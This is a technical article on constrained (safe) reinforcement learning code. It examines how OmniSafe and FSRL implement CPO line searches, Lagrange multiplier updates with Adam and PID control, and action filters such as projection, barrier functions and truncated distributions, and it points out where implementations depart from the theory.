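That test is worth running on the installed version. In any version, the second row of the table should produce a step of about (0.072, −0.122). The sign error is certain for the source with a 2023 copyright notice. Newer documentation has different argument names and moves the choice of case into a separate function. The newer OmniSafe tutorial shows the same calculations of c, b, r and s, so it still has the unit mismatch, but it omits the line that calculates ν. The package index Safety CLI lists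 0.5.0 as OmniSafe's latest version.

FSRL gets the signs right using a different sign convention. It defines b as the gradient of the negative cost, which reverses the sign of r, and then adds νH⁻¹b to the reward direction instead of subtracting it. Copying a single line from one library to the other would therefore introduce an error, even though both lines look reasonable. Safety CLI's *Fast-safe-rl* lists only one release of FSRL, version 0.1.0 from June 14, 2023.

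### When every trial step fails

FSRL calculates a step and then rescales it to length 1, measured as the Euclidean distance between the old and new network weights. This discards the length that the trust region and the cost constraint had determined. The line search then has to find a suitable length again, with ten trials that start at length 1 and shrink by a factor of 0.8 each time, down to 0.134.

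This happens to work in the two-weight problem. The correct step has a length of 0.141, and a step of length 1 would have a KL divergence of 0.5, which is 50 times the limit. The first nine trials fail, and the tenth passes with a KL divergence of 0.009. For the top row of the table, the final step is (0.116, −0.068), which is close to the correct one.

If the policy is slightly more sensitive to its weights, the tenth trial fails too. The KL divergence at that length is about 0.009 times the curvature in the direction of the step, which is 1 in the example. At a curvature of 1.2, the divergence is 0.0108, which exceeds the limit of 0.01, so the trial fails. FSRL then keeps the weights from this failed trial and continues training. At a curvature of 10, the policy it keeps has a KL divergence of 0.09, nine times the limit. The excess that CPO's theorem permits grows with the square root of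 the divergence, so it would be three times as large as at the limit for the same ε. The theorem's condition on predicted cost might not hold either.

The opposite problem occurs when changing the weights has little effect on the policy. At a curvature of 0.01, the trust region would allow an update of length 1.41, but FSRL limits it to 1. This slows learning but doesn't affect the safety guarantee.

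FSRL raises no error when all ten trials fail. The failure doesn't show in the log entry "loss/kl", which the code calculates before taking the step. It does show in "loss/step_size", because the code reduces the step length once more after the last failure. With the default settings, a value of 0.134 means that the tenth trial passed, and 0.107 means that none did. A user who sees only an average over many updates can't distinguish these cases.

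The problem can build up when FSRL updates the policy several times on the same data. Each line search measures the KL divergence from the policy that collected the data, so an early update may already reach most of the allowed divergence. Later updates still begin with a step of length 1, and any update whose trials all fail still moves the weights by 0.134.

When every trial fails, OmniSafe restores the old policy and records an acceptance step of 0. This is safe if the old policy was within the limit. Otherwise the violation continues, but the program does not adopt a step that failed its tests. FSRL could restore the old weights with only a few more lines of code, since it already keeps a copy of them for the line search.

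OmniSafe and FSRL also relax the cost test when the policy is over the limit. They accept any step that does not increase the predicted cost. The line search in the paper enforces the sampled version of the original constraint, so a policy 10 over the limit needs a predicted reduction of at least 10. The relaxed test is sensible when no permitted step can reach the limit, because a partial improvement is better than none, but the libraries also use it when a permitted step could reach the limit. Suppose the units are consistent and the full step would remove an excess of 10. If the line search shortens the step to 51% to satisfy the KL test, about 5 of the predicted excess remains. The theorem's bound on the next policy's cost must then be higher by the same amount.

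The two line searches handle invalid numbers differently. FSRL accepts a step only if all its conditions are true, and a comparison with NaN is false, so a NaN in any condition causes the step to be rejected. OmniSafe rejects a step if it meets a failure condition, and a NaN in the predicted cost does not meet one. Earlier checks on the gradients and the KL test make it unlikely that such a step is accepted, but the cost test alone would not reject it.

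OmniSafe also mishandles a KL divergence that is not finite. The code skips to the next trial without shortening the step, so it tries the same length again and normally gets the same result until no trials are left. It then restores the old policy. This does not reduce safety, but the agent misses an update that might have been possible with a shorter step.

### Changing the limit during training

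A user may want to start with a loose cost limit and tighten it as the agent improves. FSRL provides a function for this, `update_cost_limit`, which stores the new value as `cost_limit`. But the CPO update reads its limit from `_cost_limit`, with a leading underscore. Unless FSRL's parent class connects the two names, CPO continues training with the old limit.

A single call that changes the agent's limit from 25 to 10 is enough to check whether a new limit takes effect. The value of _cost_limit should change, and the log entry "loss/optim_C", which contains c, should rise by 15 for the same policy and data. The starting limit also needs checking, because FSRL's ready-made CPO agent has a default limit of 10, whereas a policy built directly has an infinite one.

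FSRL's CPO class accepts a list of critics, and its limit setting is documented as the constraint limit or limits, but the policy update uses only the first cost advantage. If a user supplies a collision critic and a speed critic, in that order, with a single numerical limit, the program trains both critics but never uses the speed advantages to choose or test a step.

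## How the Lagrange multiplier is updated

A Lagrangian method weights cost by a single number, λ, which the program updates once per round. The convergence proofs cover a particular update rule, and the libraries' documentation gives the same rule, but the code often applies a different one.

### What the proofs assume

The multiplier minimizes J(π) − λ(Jᶜ(π) − d). The derivative of this expression with respect to λ is −(Jᶜ(π) − d), so a step of size η in the opposite direction gives

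λ ← max(0, λ + η(Jᶜ(π) − d))

The maximum keeps λ from becoming negative, because a negative λ would reward the agent for incurring cost. If λ settles at a positive value, that value is roughly the extra reward the best policy could get if the cost limit rose by one unit.

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, prove that this procedure converges. If ηₖ is the multiplier's step size in round k and αₖ is the policy's, they require

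Σ ηₖ = Σ αₖ = ∞,  Σ (ηₖ² + αₖ²) < ∞,  ηₖ/αₖ → 0

For example, αₖ = k^(−0.6) and ηₖ = 1/k satisfy all three conditions. The infinite sums let λ and the policy move as far as necessary, and the finite sum of squares makes the noise average out. Because ηₖ/αₖ goes to zero, λ changes so slowly that the policy has practically converged for each value of λ before that value changes. A critic must update faster than the policy, so *Finite-Time Analysis of Three-Timescale Constrained Actor-Critic and Constrained Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2023) uses three separate step sizes.

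To prove that the final policy meets the cost limit, Tessler and colleagues also assume that every local minimum of the cost is within the limit and that λ has no upper bound. The proof also requires errors in the cost estimates to be bounded noise, which rules out systematic errors such as those caused by missing episodes.

Their second theorem is relevant to the libraries, which update λ from the episode cost but train the policy on discounted costs. The method still converges to a policy within the original limit if every local minimum of the discounted cost is also within that limit. For example, if the limit is on a robot's average torque, a policy that applies no torque minimizes both the discounted cost and the original one. The theorem does not guarantee the highest reward among the policies that comply.

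The libraries' step sizes do not satisfy these conditions. SafePO documents a rate of 0.035 for the multiplier and 0.0003 for the policy in PPO. If both stay constant, the noise never averages out, and the ratio of the multiplier's rate to the policy's stays at about 117 when it should approach zero. This ratio exaggerates the problem, because the policy takes many gradient steps for each step of λ. However, PPO and TRPO keep each new policy close to the old one, so the policy has usually not converged when λ changes. The robot experiments by Tessler and colleagues also used a nearly constant rate, which fell by at most about 0.1% over a million samples.

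### Adam in place of the written rule

OmniSafe's documentation gives the update as λ + η(J_C − d), but the code passes the gradient to whichever PyTorch optimizer the user names in `lambda_optimizer`. Plain gradient descent ("SGD") reproduces the documented rule. SafePO uses Adam, an optimizer designed for training neural networks, "for a smooth update".

Adam keeps running averages of the gradient g and of its square. With PyTorch's default settings, they are

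m ← 0.9m + 0.1g,  v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

In round t, Adam divides m by 1 − 0.9ᵗ and v by 1 − 0.999ᵗ to correct for their starting values of zero, and then changes λ by −ηm/(√v + 10⁻⁸). In the first round, the corrected m is g and the corrected v is g², so the size of the excess cancels out and the size of the step is η|g|/|g| = η. The table shows what happens at η = 0.035 if λ starts at zero and the excess stays the same.

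| Excess over the limit | λ after 1 round, written rule | λ after 1 round, Adam | λ after 10 rounds, written rule | λ after 10 rounds, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 25 | 0.875 | 0.035 | 8.75 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 35 | 0.035 | 350 | 0.35 |

Adam is practical here because the same learning rate works for costs on very different scales and one very bad round cannot raise λ into the hundreds. But it removes a bound that the proofs use. If λ started at zero and is now 0.35, the total excess so far is at most 0.35/0.035 = 10 under the written rule, but could be 10,000 under Adam.

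In later rounds, Adam responds slowly to changes in the cost because it averages past gradients. Suppose the cost is 60 for 50 rounds, with a limit of 25, and then drops to 20. The written rule would lower λ at once. Adam raises it for another 19 rounds, from 1.75 to about 1.98, because the earlier excess still dominates the average m. It then lowers λ by less than 0.01 per round at first, because the large early gradients remain in v. The average v spans about 1,000 rounds, which is longer than a full run of 10 million steps (500 rounds of 20,000 steps).

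The delay is more dangerous when λ is at zero. If the cost has long been 5 and jumps to 35, λ stays at zero for ten rounds of violations. OmniSafe's class resets a negative λ to zero after each step but does not reset Adam's running averages, so λ can't rise until the new violations outweigh the earlier low costs in m, Adam's average of past gradients.

Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, explain why momentum, the averaging in m, is a poor fit for a multiplier. They prove that ordinary momentum is equivalent to adding a term that pushes λ down when the excess is large and up when it is small, so λ rises faster while the constraint is improving and more slowly while it is getting worse. They also tuned each method by grid search on a small classification problem with known optimal multipliers. Only their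 own controller reached those values, while gradient ascent, momentum and Adam did not. The problem had no sampling noise, so these methods can oscillate even with exact measurements.

OmniSafe's tutorial gives the objective as J(π) − λJᶜ(π), which omits the cost limit d. Minimizing this over λ would drive the multiplier to infinity at any positive cost, so the limit would effectively be zero. The update rule further down the page does include d. The tutorial also updates the multiplier after the policy, whereas the OmniSafe source updates λ first. The code's order is better; Sohrabi and colleagues cite results that such alternating updates converge faster and avoid some of the divergence that simultaneous updates cause.

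### An upper cap on λ

OmniSafe lets the user set an upper bound on λ but applies none by default. If the task needs a larger multiplier than the cap, λ rises to the cap and stays there. The program then maximizes reward minus a fixed penalty on cost, and the exact value of d no longer matters. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that when their assumption about local minima fails, the constraint is likewise only a regularizing term, and the cap sets its maximum strength.

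The effect can be abrupt, as in the earlier example of a robot with two routes. The robot switches from the fast route (reward 10, cost 50) to the slow one (reward 0, cost 0) only when λ passes 0.2. If λ is capped at 0.19, the robot therefore incurs a cost of 50 in every episode, whether the limit is 25 or 1.

A sufficiently high cap does no harm, and some proofs include one to keep λ bounded. In the setting of the averaging theorem above, the required multiplier is at most R/ξ, where R is the largest possible difference in reward and ξ is the margin by which some policy's cost falls below the limit. For the two routes, this bound is 10/25 = 0.4. R and ξ are usually unknown for a neural network on a new task, so the practical warning sign that the cap may be too low is a logged λ that stays at the cap while the cost is above the limit.

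In *Issues about cup*, SafePO user GoodEureka reports this pattern in CUP, an algorithm that first improves the reward and then moves the policy back toward the limit in a second stage. In a run on PointGoal1 with a limit of 25, λ very quickly reached its cap of 0.2. At the configured rate of 0.035, Adam could get there in six rounds out of 500. The second stage usually stopped after one update because the policy had already moved too far, and training behaved like unconstrained PPO. GoodEureka was asking a question about one seed and named two possible causes, the cap and the early stop. Raising only the cap would show how much of the failure is due to the cap.

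A slow learning rate can have the same effect as a cap. If the cost exceeds its limit by a constant amount, Adam with a learning rate of 0.035 raises λ by only 17.5 in 500 rounds. In a program that does not normalize rewards, multiplying all rewards by 10 would raise the λ a task needs from, for example, 4 to 40, and training would end before λ reached 40.

### What λ weighs after rescaling

OmniSafe, like SafePO, divides the combined advantage by 1 + λ, and FSRL turns on a setting called rescaling by default. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, introduced the division because a large λ would otherwise make the policy's updates large enough to destabilize learning. With u = λ/(1 + λ), the combined advantage is

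(1 − u) × reward advantage − u × cost advantage

Cost has 17% of the weight at λ = 0.2, half at λ = 1, and 90% at λ = 9. Dividing the reward and cost terms by the same positive number does not change which policy is best for a given λ, so the division is compatible with the theory. It also has no effect on TRPO's step, because the trust region determines the step's length.

Normalizing the two advantages separately does change the trade-off. If a program divides the reward advantages by their standard deviation σᵣ and the cost advantages by theirs, σ꜀, the multiplier that actually applies is

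λ × σᵣ/σ꜀

The penalty on each unit of cost can change while λ stays the same. In the earlier example, σ꜀ shrinks as unsafe steps become rarer, so the same λ penalizes each unit of cost about 16 times as heavily.

In CPO, this kind of rescaling changed the constraint itself. A Lagrangian method is less affected, because λ keeps adjusting until the measured cost is at the limit, whatever its units. But the logged λ no longer measures how much reward a unit of cost is worth, and a cap or learning rate for λ taken from one program may be far too low or too high in another.

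Stooke and colleagues propose deliberately rescaling the cost gradient to give λ a stable meaning. They multiply it by the ratio of the reward gradient's length to the cost gradient's length, so that both gradients have equal influence at λ = 1. They tested this on PointGoal1 with rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10. Learning was nearly identical across the three scales with the correction, but differed drastically without it.

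### Oscillation and PID control

Under the written rule, λ and the cost tend to oscillate even when the code follows the rule exactly. λ rises as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost comes back down to the limit. By then λ is too high, so the cost falls well below the limit, and λ takes time to come down again. Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or overshoot that settled slowly in most Safety Gym environments.

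They borrowed a remedy from control engineering, where the written rule is known as integral control because it responds to the accumulated excess. Their PID rule adds a proportional term for the current excess and a derivative term for a recent rise in cost:

λ = max(0, K_P × excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × rise in cost)

The update sets the accumulated excess and the rise to zero whenever they would be negative. When K_P and K_D are zero, the update is essentially the old rule with η = K_I.

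On DoggoGoal2, where a four-legged robot walks to goals among hazards, Stooke and colleagues tried a wide range of values for K_I with a limit of 50 and four runs per setting. Higher values made the oscillations smaller and eventually removed them, but λ then swung between extremes and the return fell. Adding the proportional term kept returns high with fewer violations. The proofs require the multiplier to update slowly, but in these experiments slow updates without the proportional term gave the worst oscillations.

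OmniSafe's documentation of PID control gives a different formula, which adds all three terms to the previous λ. That would turn the proportional term into an integral one and the integral term into a double integral, which is much more prone to oscillation. The formula also contains a learning rate that the class does not accept as an argument, so it cannot describe the code exactly. A short test can show which rule the code uses. With K_P and K_D at zero and a constant cost of 50 against a limit of 25, λ should rise by the same amount each round under the published rule and by growing amounts under the documented one.

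FSRL uses a PID controller for all its Lagrangian methods, with default proportional, integral and derivative gains of 0.05, 0.0005 and 0.1. Unlike Adam, the controller responds to the size of the excess, which makes it sensitive to noise. If each round contains one episode and the cost goes from 1 to 50, the proportional and derivative terms together rise by 7.35, while the integral term changes by about 0.01. Sohrabi and colleagues had the same problem in a fair classification experiment, where the proportional term amplified noise until they applied it to a running average of the excess. Stooke and colleagues also smoothed the proportional and derivative terms.

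Other researchers have found less benefit from PID control. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, say that both the classical and PID rules still oscillate and often violate constraints. Their controller, which treats unpredicted changes in cost as disturbances to cancel, reduced violations by up to 74%.

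### Fixed, adaptive and PID multipliers compared

In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) tested how much the multiplier matters. They used four OmniSafe navigation tasks (Circle1, Goal1, Button1 and Push1) with a simple point robot and a cost limit of 25. For each task, they trained PPO with 25 fixed values of λ for 10 million steps and averaged the results over ten seeds. They took the value at which the cost curve crossed the limit as the best fixed multiplier.

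This value rose from Circle1 to Button1 but fell for Push1, the hardest task, so it did not simply increase with difficulty. Higher multipliers reduced the return.

The adaptive multiplier matched the best fixed one on Circle1 and Goal1 and earned a higher return on Button1 and Push1. Spoor and colleagues attribute the higher returns to λ starting near zero, which lets the agent learn to earn reward before the penalty grows and makes it reduce its cost. The advantage therefore comes from a period of violating the limit, which is acceptable in a simulator but could be dangerous on a real robot. They also trained with limits of 10, 50, 100, 150 and 200, and the cost approached the chosen limit each time.

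They then compared gradient ascent with PID control in longer runs, averaging the results over six seeds. The violation columns below give the share of time steps on which the cost was above 25, counted from when the cost first reached the limit. The returns are the best achieved while the cost was within the limit.

| Task | Violations, gradient ascent | Violations, PID | Best return, gradient ascent | Best return, PID |
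|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle1 | 44.7% | 17.3% | 46.99 | 47.82 |
| Goal1 | 47.3% | Limit never reached | 18.76 | Limit never reached |
| Button1 | 24.4% | 26.6% | 5.23 | 4.17 |
| Push1 | 20.8% | 2.2% | 3.04 | 3.63 |

PID control made λ much steadier but did not consistently reduce violations. Spoor and colleagues conclude that it needs careful tuning and may only replace one kind of instability with another.

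Their settings make this a weak test of PID control in general. They used a single configuration, with K_P = K_I = 0.0001 and K_D = 0. Stooke and colleagues had used a K_P 100 times as large as K_I on PointGoal1, so the proportional term, meant to damp oscillations, was far weaker here. The integral term was also slow. At an excess of 25, it raises λ by 0.0025 per round, while gradient ascent at a rate of 0.035 adds 0.035 with Adam or 0.875 with the written rule. The PID controller would need about 1,600 rounds, or 32 million steps, to reach a λ of 4, which may be why it never reached the limit on Goal1. The slow rate could also explain the smoother λ.

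Spoor and colleagues also question whether violations during training are the right thing to minimize, since Lagrangian methods approach the cost limit only in the long run. They suggest deploying the best policy found during training. Choosing it by logged cost favors policies whose cost was low by chance in that round, so the chosen policy needs a test on new episodes.

A later version of the study applies the rescaling by gradient lengths and adds SAC-Lagrangian on Circle1. PPO-Lagrangian (ten seeds) gave a better trade-off between return and cost than SAC-Lagrangian (five seeds).

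### How well tuned multipliers do in practice

Despite these departures from theory, Lagrangian methods often get close to the limit. They did so in the experiments of Ray and colleagues, and *GUARD* (2023), another benchmark, found them generally the most effective group on safety, ahead of CPO-based methods. Tessler and colleagues set a 25% limit on the average torque of six simulated robots. With their adaptive multiplier, the averages ranged from 15.2% to 26.7%, and three were slightly over the limit. With λ fixed at 0.1, one robot averaged 32.8%, and another averaged 13.9% but earned no reward.

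The feedback explains much of this success. If λ settles at a positive value, the logged average must be at the limit, even if the program uses Adam, mixes discounted and episode costs or normalizes its advantages. Good results are therefore evidence that the controller worked on that task and for that average, but much weaker evidence that the program satisfies the assumptions of a convergence theorem, because a program that violates several of them can produce the same curve.

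Low costs can also mean that λ is too high. In *Safety Gymnasium*'s results for robots controlled by several agents, a Lagrangian version of PPO had a cost below 0.7 on six of eight speed-limited tasks. On one of the six, a HalfCheetah divided between agents, it earned a reward of 1,751, while a CPO-based method earned 2,470 at a cost of 32. On the Swimmer task, the Lagrangian method had a cost of 59.7.

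## Filters that block or correct unsafe actions

An action filter checks each action before the robot carries it out and changes any that could lead to a violation, whereas a Lagrange multiplier responds to costs the agent has already incurred. The filter's guarantee covers every step rather than an average over episodes or policies. It holds only if the robot receives exactly the action the filter outputs, but training programs often change the action after the filter has run.

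### Five ways to keep actions safe

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts the methods with hard guarantees into masking, replacement and projection. All three need a check that approves an action only if it is certain to be safe, so the check may reject some safe actions. It computes a set that contains every state the system could reach next, then confirms that all of those states are safe and that each has at least one approved action.

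Control barrier functions and shields are two common ways to build such a filter.

| Method | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Masking | Lets the agent choose only among approved actions |
| Replacement | Swaps an unsafe action for a random approved one or for the output of a failsafe controller, such as braking |
| Projection | Swaps an unsafe action for the closest approved one |
| Control barrier function | Limits how fast the robot may approach the edge of a safe region |
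| Shield | Blocks actions that a model-checking tool has found too likely to lead to an unsafe state |

A barrier function h(x) is zero or positive when state x is safe. It could be the distance to a wall, for example. Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, give the condition as

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The robot may approach the wall, but more and more slowly as it gets closer. The program then finds the closest action that meets this condition, so the method is a form of projection.

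Krasowski and colleagues tested masking, replacement and projection on a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. All three kept the system safe, and replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms.

### What a projection filter guarantees

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, define their filter as

Φ(x, u) = the action ũ in U that minimizes ½‖ũ − u‖², subject to s(x, ũ) ≤ 0

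Here u is the action the policy sampled, U contains all the actions the robot can perform, and s(x, ũ) ≤ 0 describes the safe ones. In the balancing tasks, an action is safe if the next state is certain to lie in a robust control invariant set. From any state in such a set, some action keeps the system inside it under every disturbance up to a known size.

If the first state is in this set, every later state is too, whatever the policy does. At each step a safe action exists, the filter applies one, and the next state is again in the set. The argument holds only if the model's predicted states include the real next state, the solver finds a solution, and the robot carries out exactly the filter's output. Markgraf and colleagues also assume that the safe actions form a convex set, which makes the closest safe action unique but isn't needed for safety.

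*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh et al., 2025) proves that a filter need not reduce the reward that the agent can eventually earn. The theorem assumes a perfect filter, which changes an action only if it could take the agent out of the largest set of states where the agent can stay safe forever. If every episode starts in that set, the agent never leaves it during training. An algorithm that converges on ordinary tasks also converges on the filtered one. A policy whose return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered task is also within ε of the best safe policy's return, provided the same filter runs at deployment. A filter built on a smaller invariant set would still be safe but could reduce the reward.

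Two filters were tested on a simulated car in two Safety Gymnasium tasks, with five training runs per method. The first simulated the proposed action followed by a fallback policy and checked that the car could reach a safe state, such as a standstill. It had no violations. The second used a neural network to predict whether the state was safe and had some violations, though fewer than CPO or an unfiltered learner. The first filter probably avoided violations because its simulation matched the environment, which would be much harder to achieve for a real car.

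Users can easily miss that the filter must stay in place at deployment, because the saved policy network runs without it and raises no error. In the quadrotor task of Markgraf and colleagues, one trained policy proposed unsafe actions at almost every step. It needed 194 corrections per test episode, and no method averaged more than 200.

### From the sampled action to the robot

A program typically samples an action, filters it, rescales or clips it to the robot's range, applies it and stores it for training. The safety guarantee can fail if the filter and the rescaling use different units or run in the wrong order.

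The pendulum in the same study accepts inputs from −8 to 8, while many policies produce numbers from −1 to 1, which the program must multiply by 8. Suppose that in some state only inputs from −8 to 2 are safe. If the filter applies these physical limits before the rescaling, it allows every number the policy can produce. A sampled action of 0.9 passes unchanged, and the pendulum then receives 7.2. The filter would report no interventions, so a user could wrongly conclude that the policy had learned to be safe.

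Clipping after the filter can also undo a correction. Suppose a quadrotor has two motors with thrusts between 0 and 1 and needs a total thrust of at least 1.5 to stay in the safe set. The policy samples (1, 0). A filter that ignores the motor limits returns (1.25, 0.25), the closest point with a total of 1.5. Clipping changes this to (1, 0.25), which has a total of only 1.25. If the filter includes the motor limits, it returns (1, 0.5), which is safe and needs no clipping. Markgraf and colleagues avoid the problem by searching only within U. Clipping is harmless if the safe actions form a separate range for each motor and these ranges overlap the motor limits.

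Random exploration also has to come before the last filter. Markgraf and colleagues describe an earlier method that projects the mean of the policy's distribution onto the safe set, samples around it, and then projects the sample. Without the second projection, half of the samples would be unsafe when the mean lies on a flat boundary.

In all of these cases, the program can record the action at the last point before the simulator or motor receives it and test whether that action satisfies s(x, ũ) ≤ 0 in physical units.

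### What the trainer stores

A policy gradient method makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive. To do this, it needs the sampled action and the probability that the policy gave it. If the program treats the filter as part of the environment, the agent's action is the unfiltered action u, and the environment applies the filtered action Φ(x, u) in response, so it is correct to store u and its probability.

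| Stored action | Stored probability | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | That of the unfiltered action | Correct gradient for the filtered task |
| Filtered | That of the filtered action under the unfiltered policy | Biased gradient |
| Filtered | That of the unfiltered action | Wrong probability ratio, even before the first update |

As an example of the bias in the second row, suppose a policy samples an action u from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a filter changes every positive action to 0. All actions are equally good, but the critic underestimates the state's value by 1, so every action has an advantage of 1. The correct gradient for the mean is the average of u, which is zero. If the gradient is computed with the filtered actions, it is the average of min(u, 0), or about −0.40. Training therefore shifts the policy toward negative actions even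 though all actions are equally good. If the critic overestimates the value by 1, training shifts the policy toward positive, unsafe actions.

The case in the third row causes errors in PPO and CPO, which use the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. Suppose the same policy samples 2 and the filter changes it to 0. The program computes the new probability for 0 but divides it by the stored probability for 2, so the ratio is e² ≈ 7.4 although the policy has not changed. An auditor can check for this by printing the ratios before the first update, when they should all be 1.

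In each of these cases the filter still keeps the robot safe, so the violation count stays at zero. But the convergence proofs no longer apply, because the program isn't following the gradient of the filtered task. CPO's bound can apply to a filtered task if the program stores the data correctly, but it then limits the cost of the policy and filter together, not the policy alone.

Methods that train a critic to estimate the value Q(x, u) of each action need the same consistency. If the critic trains on filtered actions, the program must also filter the next action when it computes the training target. Otherwise it evaluates the critic on unsafe actions that never appear in the training data.

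### Filtering in the environment or in the policy

The filter can also be the last layer of the policy. Training then passes gradients back through the projection, so the gradients account for how the filtered action changes with the sampled one. Markgraf and colleagues compared this design with one that places the filter in the environment.

Both designs lose information because the filter maps many unsafe actions to the same safe one. If it changes every positive action to 0, then 0.1 and 3 have identical consequences. With the filter in the environment, an accurate critic gives both actions the same value, so the agent gets no signal that 0.1 is closer to being safe. With the filter in the policy, the derivative of the projection is zero at both actions, so the critic's gradient doesn't reach the policy, whether or not the critic is accurate.

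Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable value is the same in both designs. For random policies trained with a critic that depends only on the state, they also prove that the individual updates are identical. Their results with A2C, an algorithm of this type, agree with the second proof. On the pendulum, for example, both designs had an average return of −177.09.

The designs differ for TD3, which learns a deterministic policy. The remedies penalize the squared distance between the sampled and filtered actions. This penalty reduces the reward in the environment, while in the policy it either enters the loss directly or trains a second critic to predict future penalties. The table gives average returns over seven training runs, each tested with ten seeds.

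| Task | Filter in environment | With penalty | Filter in policy | With better remedy | Training time, policy ÷ environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 | 6.0 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 | 12.0 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | 3.6 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 | 12.3 |

Without a remedy, the filter in the environment did better than the filter in the policy on three of the four tasks. With a remedy, the filter in the policy matched or beat the filter in the environment on all four, but training took several times as long. The comparison somewhat favors the remedies because the table shows the best of four penalty weights for each, and the policy column also shows only the better of two methods.

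A penalty meant to reduce corrections can increase them. With A2C on the navigation task, a penalty weight of 1 raised the number of corrections from 57 to 100 per episode and lowered the return from −19.5 to −50.2. On the quadrotor, however, the same weight cut corrections from 200 to 64.

### Truncated action distributions

Masking is simple when the agent has a list of actions to choose from. For continuous actions, a program can cut off the part of the policy's distribution outside the safe set and rescale the rest so that its total probability is 1. The log-probability of a safe action is then

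log π(a|s) − log Z(s)

where Z(s) is the probability that the original policy would have chosen a safe action. Z is hard to compute for complicated safe sets, so earlier work left it out and used the original log-probability.

Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026), in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, note that the gradient may point in the wrong direction when Z is left out. Suppose the original distribution has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the safe actions are those from 1 to 2. The average safe action is about 1.38. If the agent tries 1.2 and it turns out well, the policy should lower its mean, because this makes 1.2 more likely relative to other safe actions. The correct gradient is 1.2 − 1.38 = −0.18. Without Z it is +1.2, so the program raises the mean.

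Stolz and colleagues compute Z exactly when the safe set is a box and approximate it with boxes when the set is a polytope, a shape with flat sides. They trained PPO and SAC ten times each on navigation tasks in two and three dimensions and on a quadrotor task. Programs that left out Z failed to learn either navigation task, while those that used exact or approximate values did much better. On the quadrotor, SAC with exact values was among the best methods, while SAC with the same boxes but without Z learned nothing. The exception was PPO on the quadrotor with polytopes, where leaving out Z worked slightly better than approximating it.

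Every version in this comparison sampled only safe actions, so a count of unsafe actions could not have revealed the error in the probabilities. The error showed up in the returns.

The paper also contains a formula error that a programmer could copy. When the safe set is several separate boxes, the formula for entropy (the measure of randomness that SAC rewards) adds the boxes' entropies without weighting them by their probabilities. For a uniform distribution over two separate intervals of length 2, the correct entropy is log 4 ≈ 1.39, but the formula gives log 8 ≈ 2.08. The experiments used single boxes and polytopes, so this error should not have affected them.

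Sampling can also depart from the stated distribution. If few of the original policy's actions are safe, drawing until one is safe could take arbitrarily long, so Stolz and colleagues set a maximum number of draws, which was 100 in their timing test. If the draws run out, the program switches to a random walk inside the safe set when that set is convex. For other sets, they suggest using a known safe action and acknowledge that this introduces a bias. The policy's formula does not include that action's extra probability.

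### When the solver finds no safe action

Markgraf and colleagues define their filter only for states with at least one safe action. A robot can end up in a state with no safe action if it starts there or meets a larger disturbance than the model allows. For example, a robot moving toward a wall at 2 m/s needs 2 m to stop if it can brake at only 1 m/s², so it has no safe action when the wall is 1 m away.

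A strict solver reports that the problem has no solution, and the program has to do something else. A common choice is to add a slack variable ξ, which lets the solver violate the constraint at a price:

minimize ½‖ũ − u‖² + ρξ, subject to s(x, ũ) ≤ ξ and ξ ≥ 0

The solver now returns an answer whenever the robot has any action available. Near the wall, a large ρ would make the robot brake as hard as possible, which is sensible. But the guarantee no longer holds when ξ exceeds zero, and the program raises no error unless someone checks ξ.

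Slack can let the filter return an unsafe action even when a safe one exists. Suppose only actions up to 0 are safe, s(x, ũ) = ũ, and ρ = 100. If the policy samples 1, the filter correctly returns 0. If it samples 200, the filter returns 100, because correcting the action further would add more to the objective than it would remove from the slack penalty. If the penalty is ½ρξ² instead of ρξ, the filter changes 1 to 1/(1 + ρ), or about 0.01, so every correction leaves a small violation.

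The most misleading case is a constraint that does not depend on the action. Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024) explain in *POLICEd RL* that basic barrier functions need the action to affect the first derivative of the constraint. A position limit meets this requirement if the robot controls its velocity, but not if it controls its acceleration. If h is the distance to a wall and v is the speed toward it, the barrier condition is v ≤ α(h), which contains no acceleration. A strict solver would approve every action until the robot was moving too fast, then report failure. With slack, the solver returns every sampled action unchanged, and the program appears to run normally. Logging the slack ξ and how often the filter changes an action would reveal the problem.

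### Violations between two checks

The barrier condition guarantees safety if it holds at every instant, but a program checks it only at intervals and holds the action constant in between. Suppose a robot controls its speed, is 0.1 m from a wall and uses α(h) = 10h, with h in meters and α in meters per second. The condition lets it approach the wall at up to 1 m/s. At that speed, if the program checks every 0.05 s, the robot covers half the distance before the next check. If the program checks every 0.2 s, the robot travels 0.2 m and ends up 0.1 m past the wall, although the condition held at the check. With this α, the interval must be at most 0.1 s to guarantee that the robot doesn't pass the wall.

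A violation can also happen entirely between two checks. A robot moving at 2 m/s with a check every 0.1 s can pass through a pole 0.1 m wide and be clear of it at both checks. If the simulator also records costs only when the checks run, the logged cost is zero.

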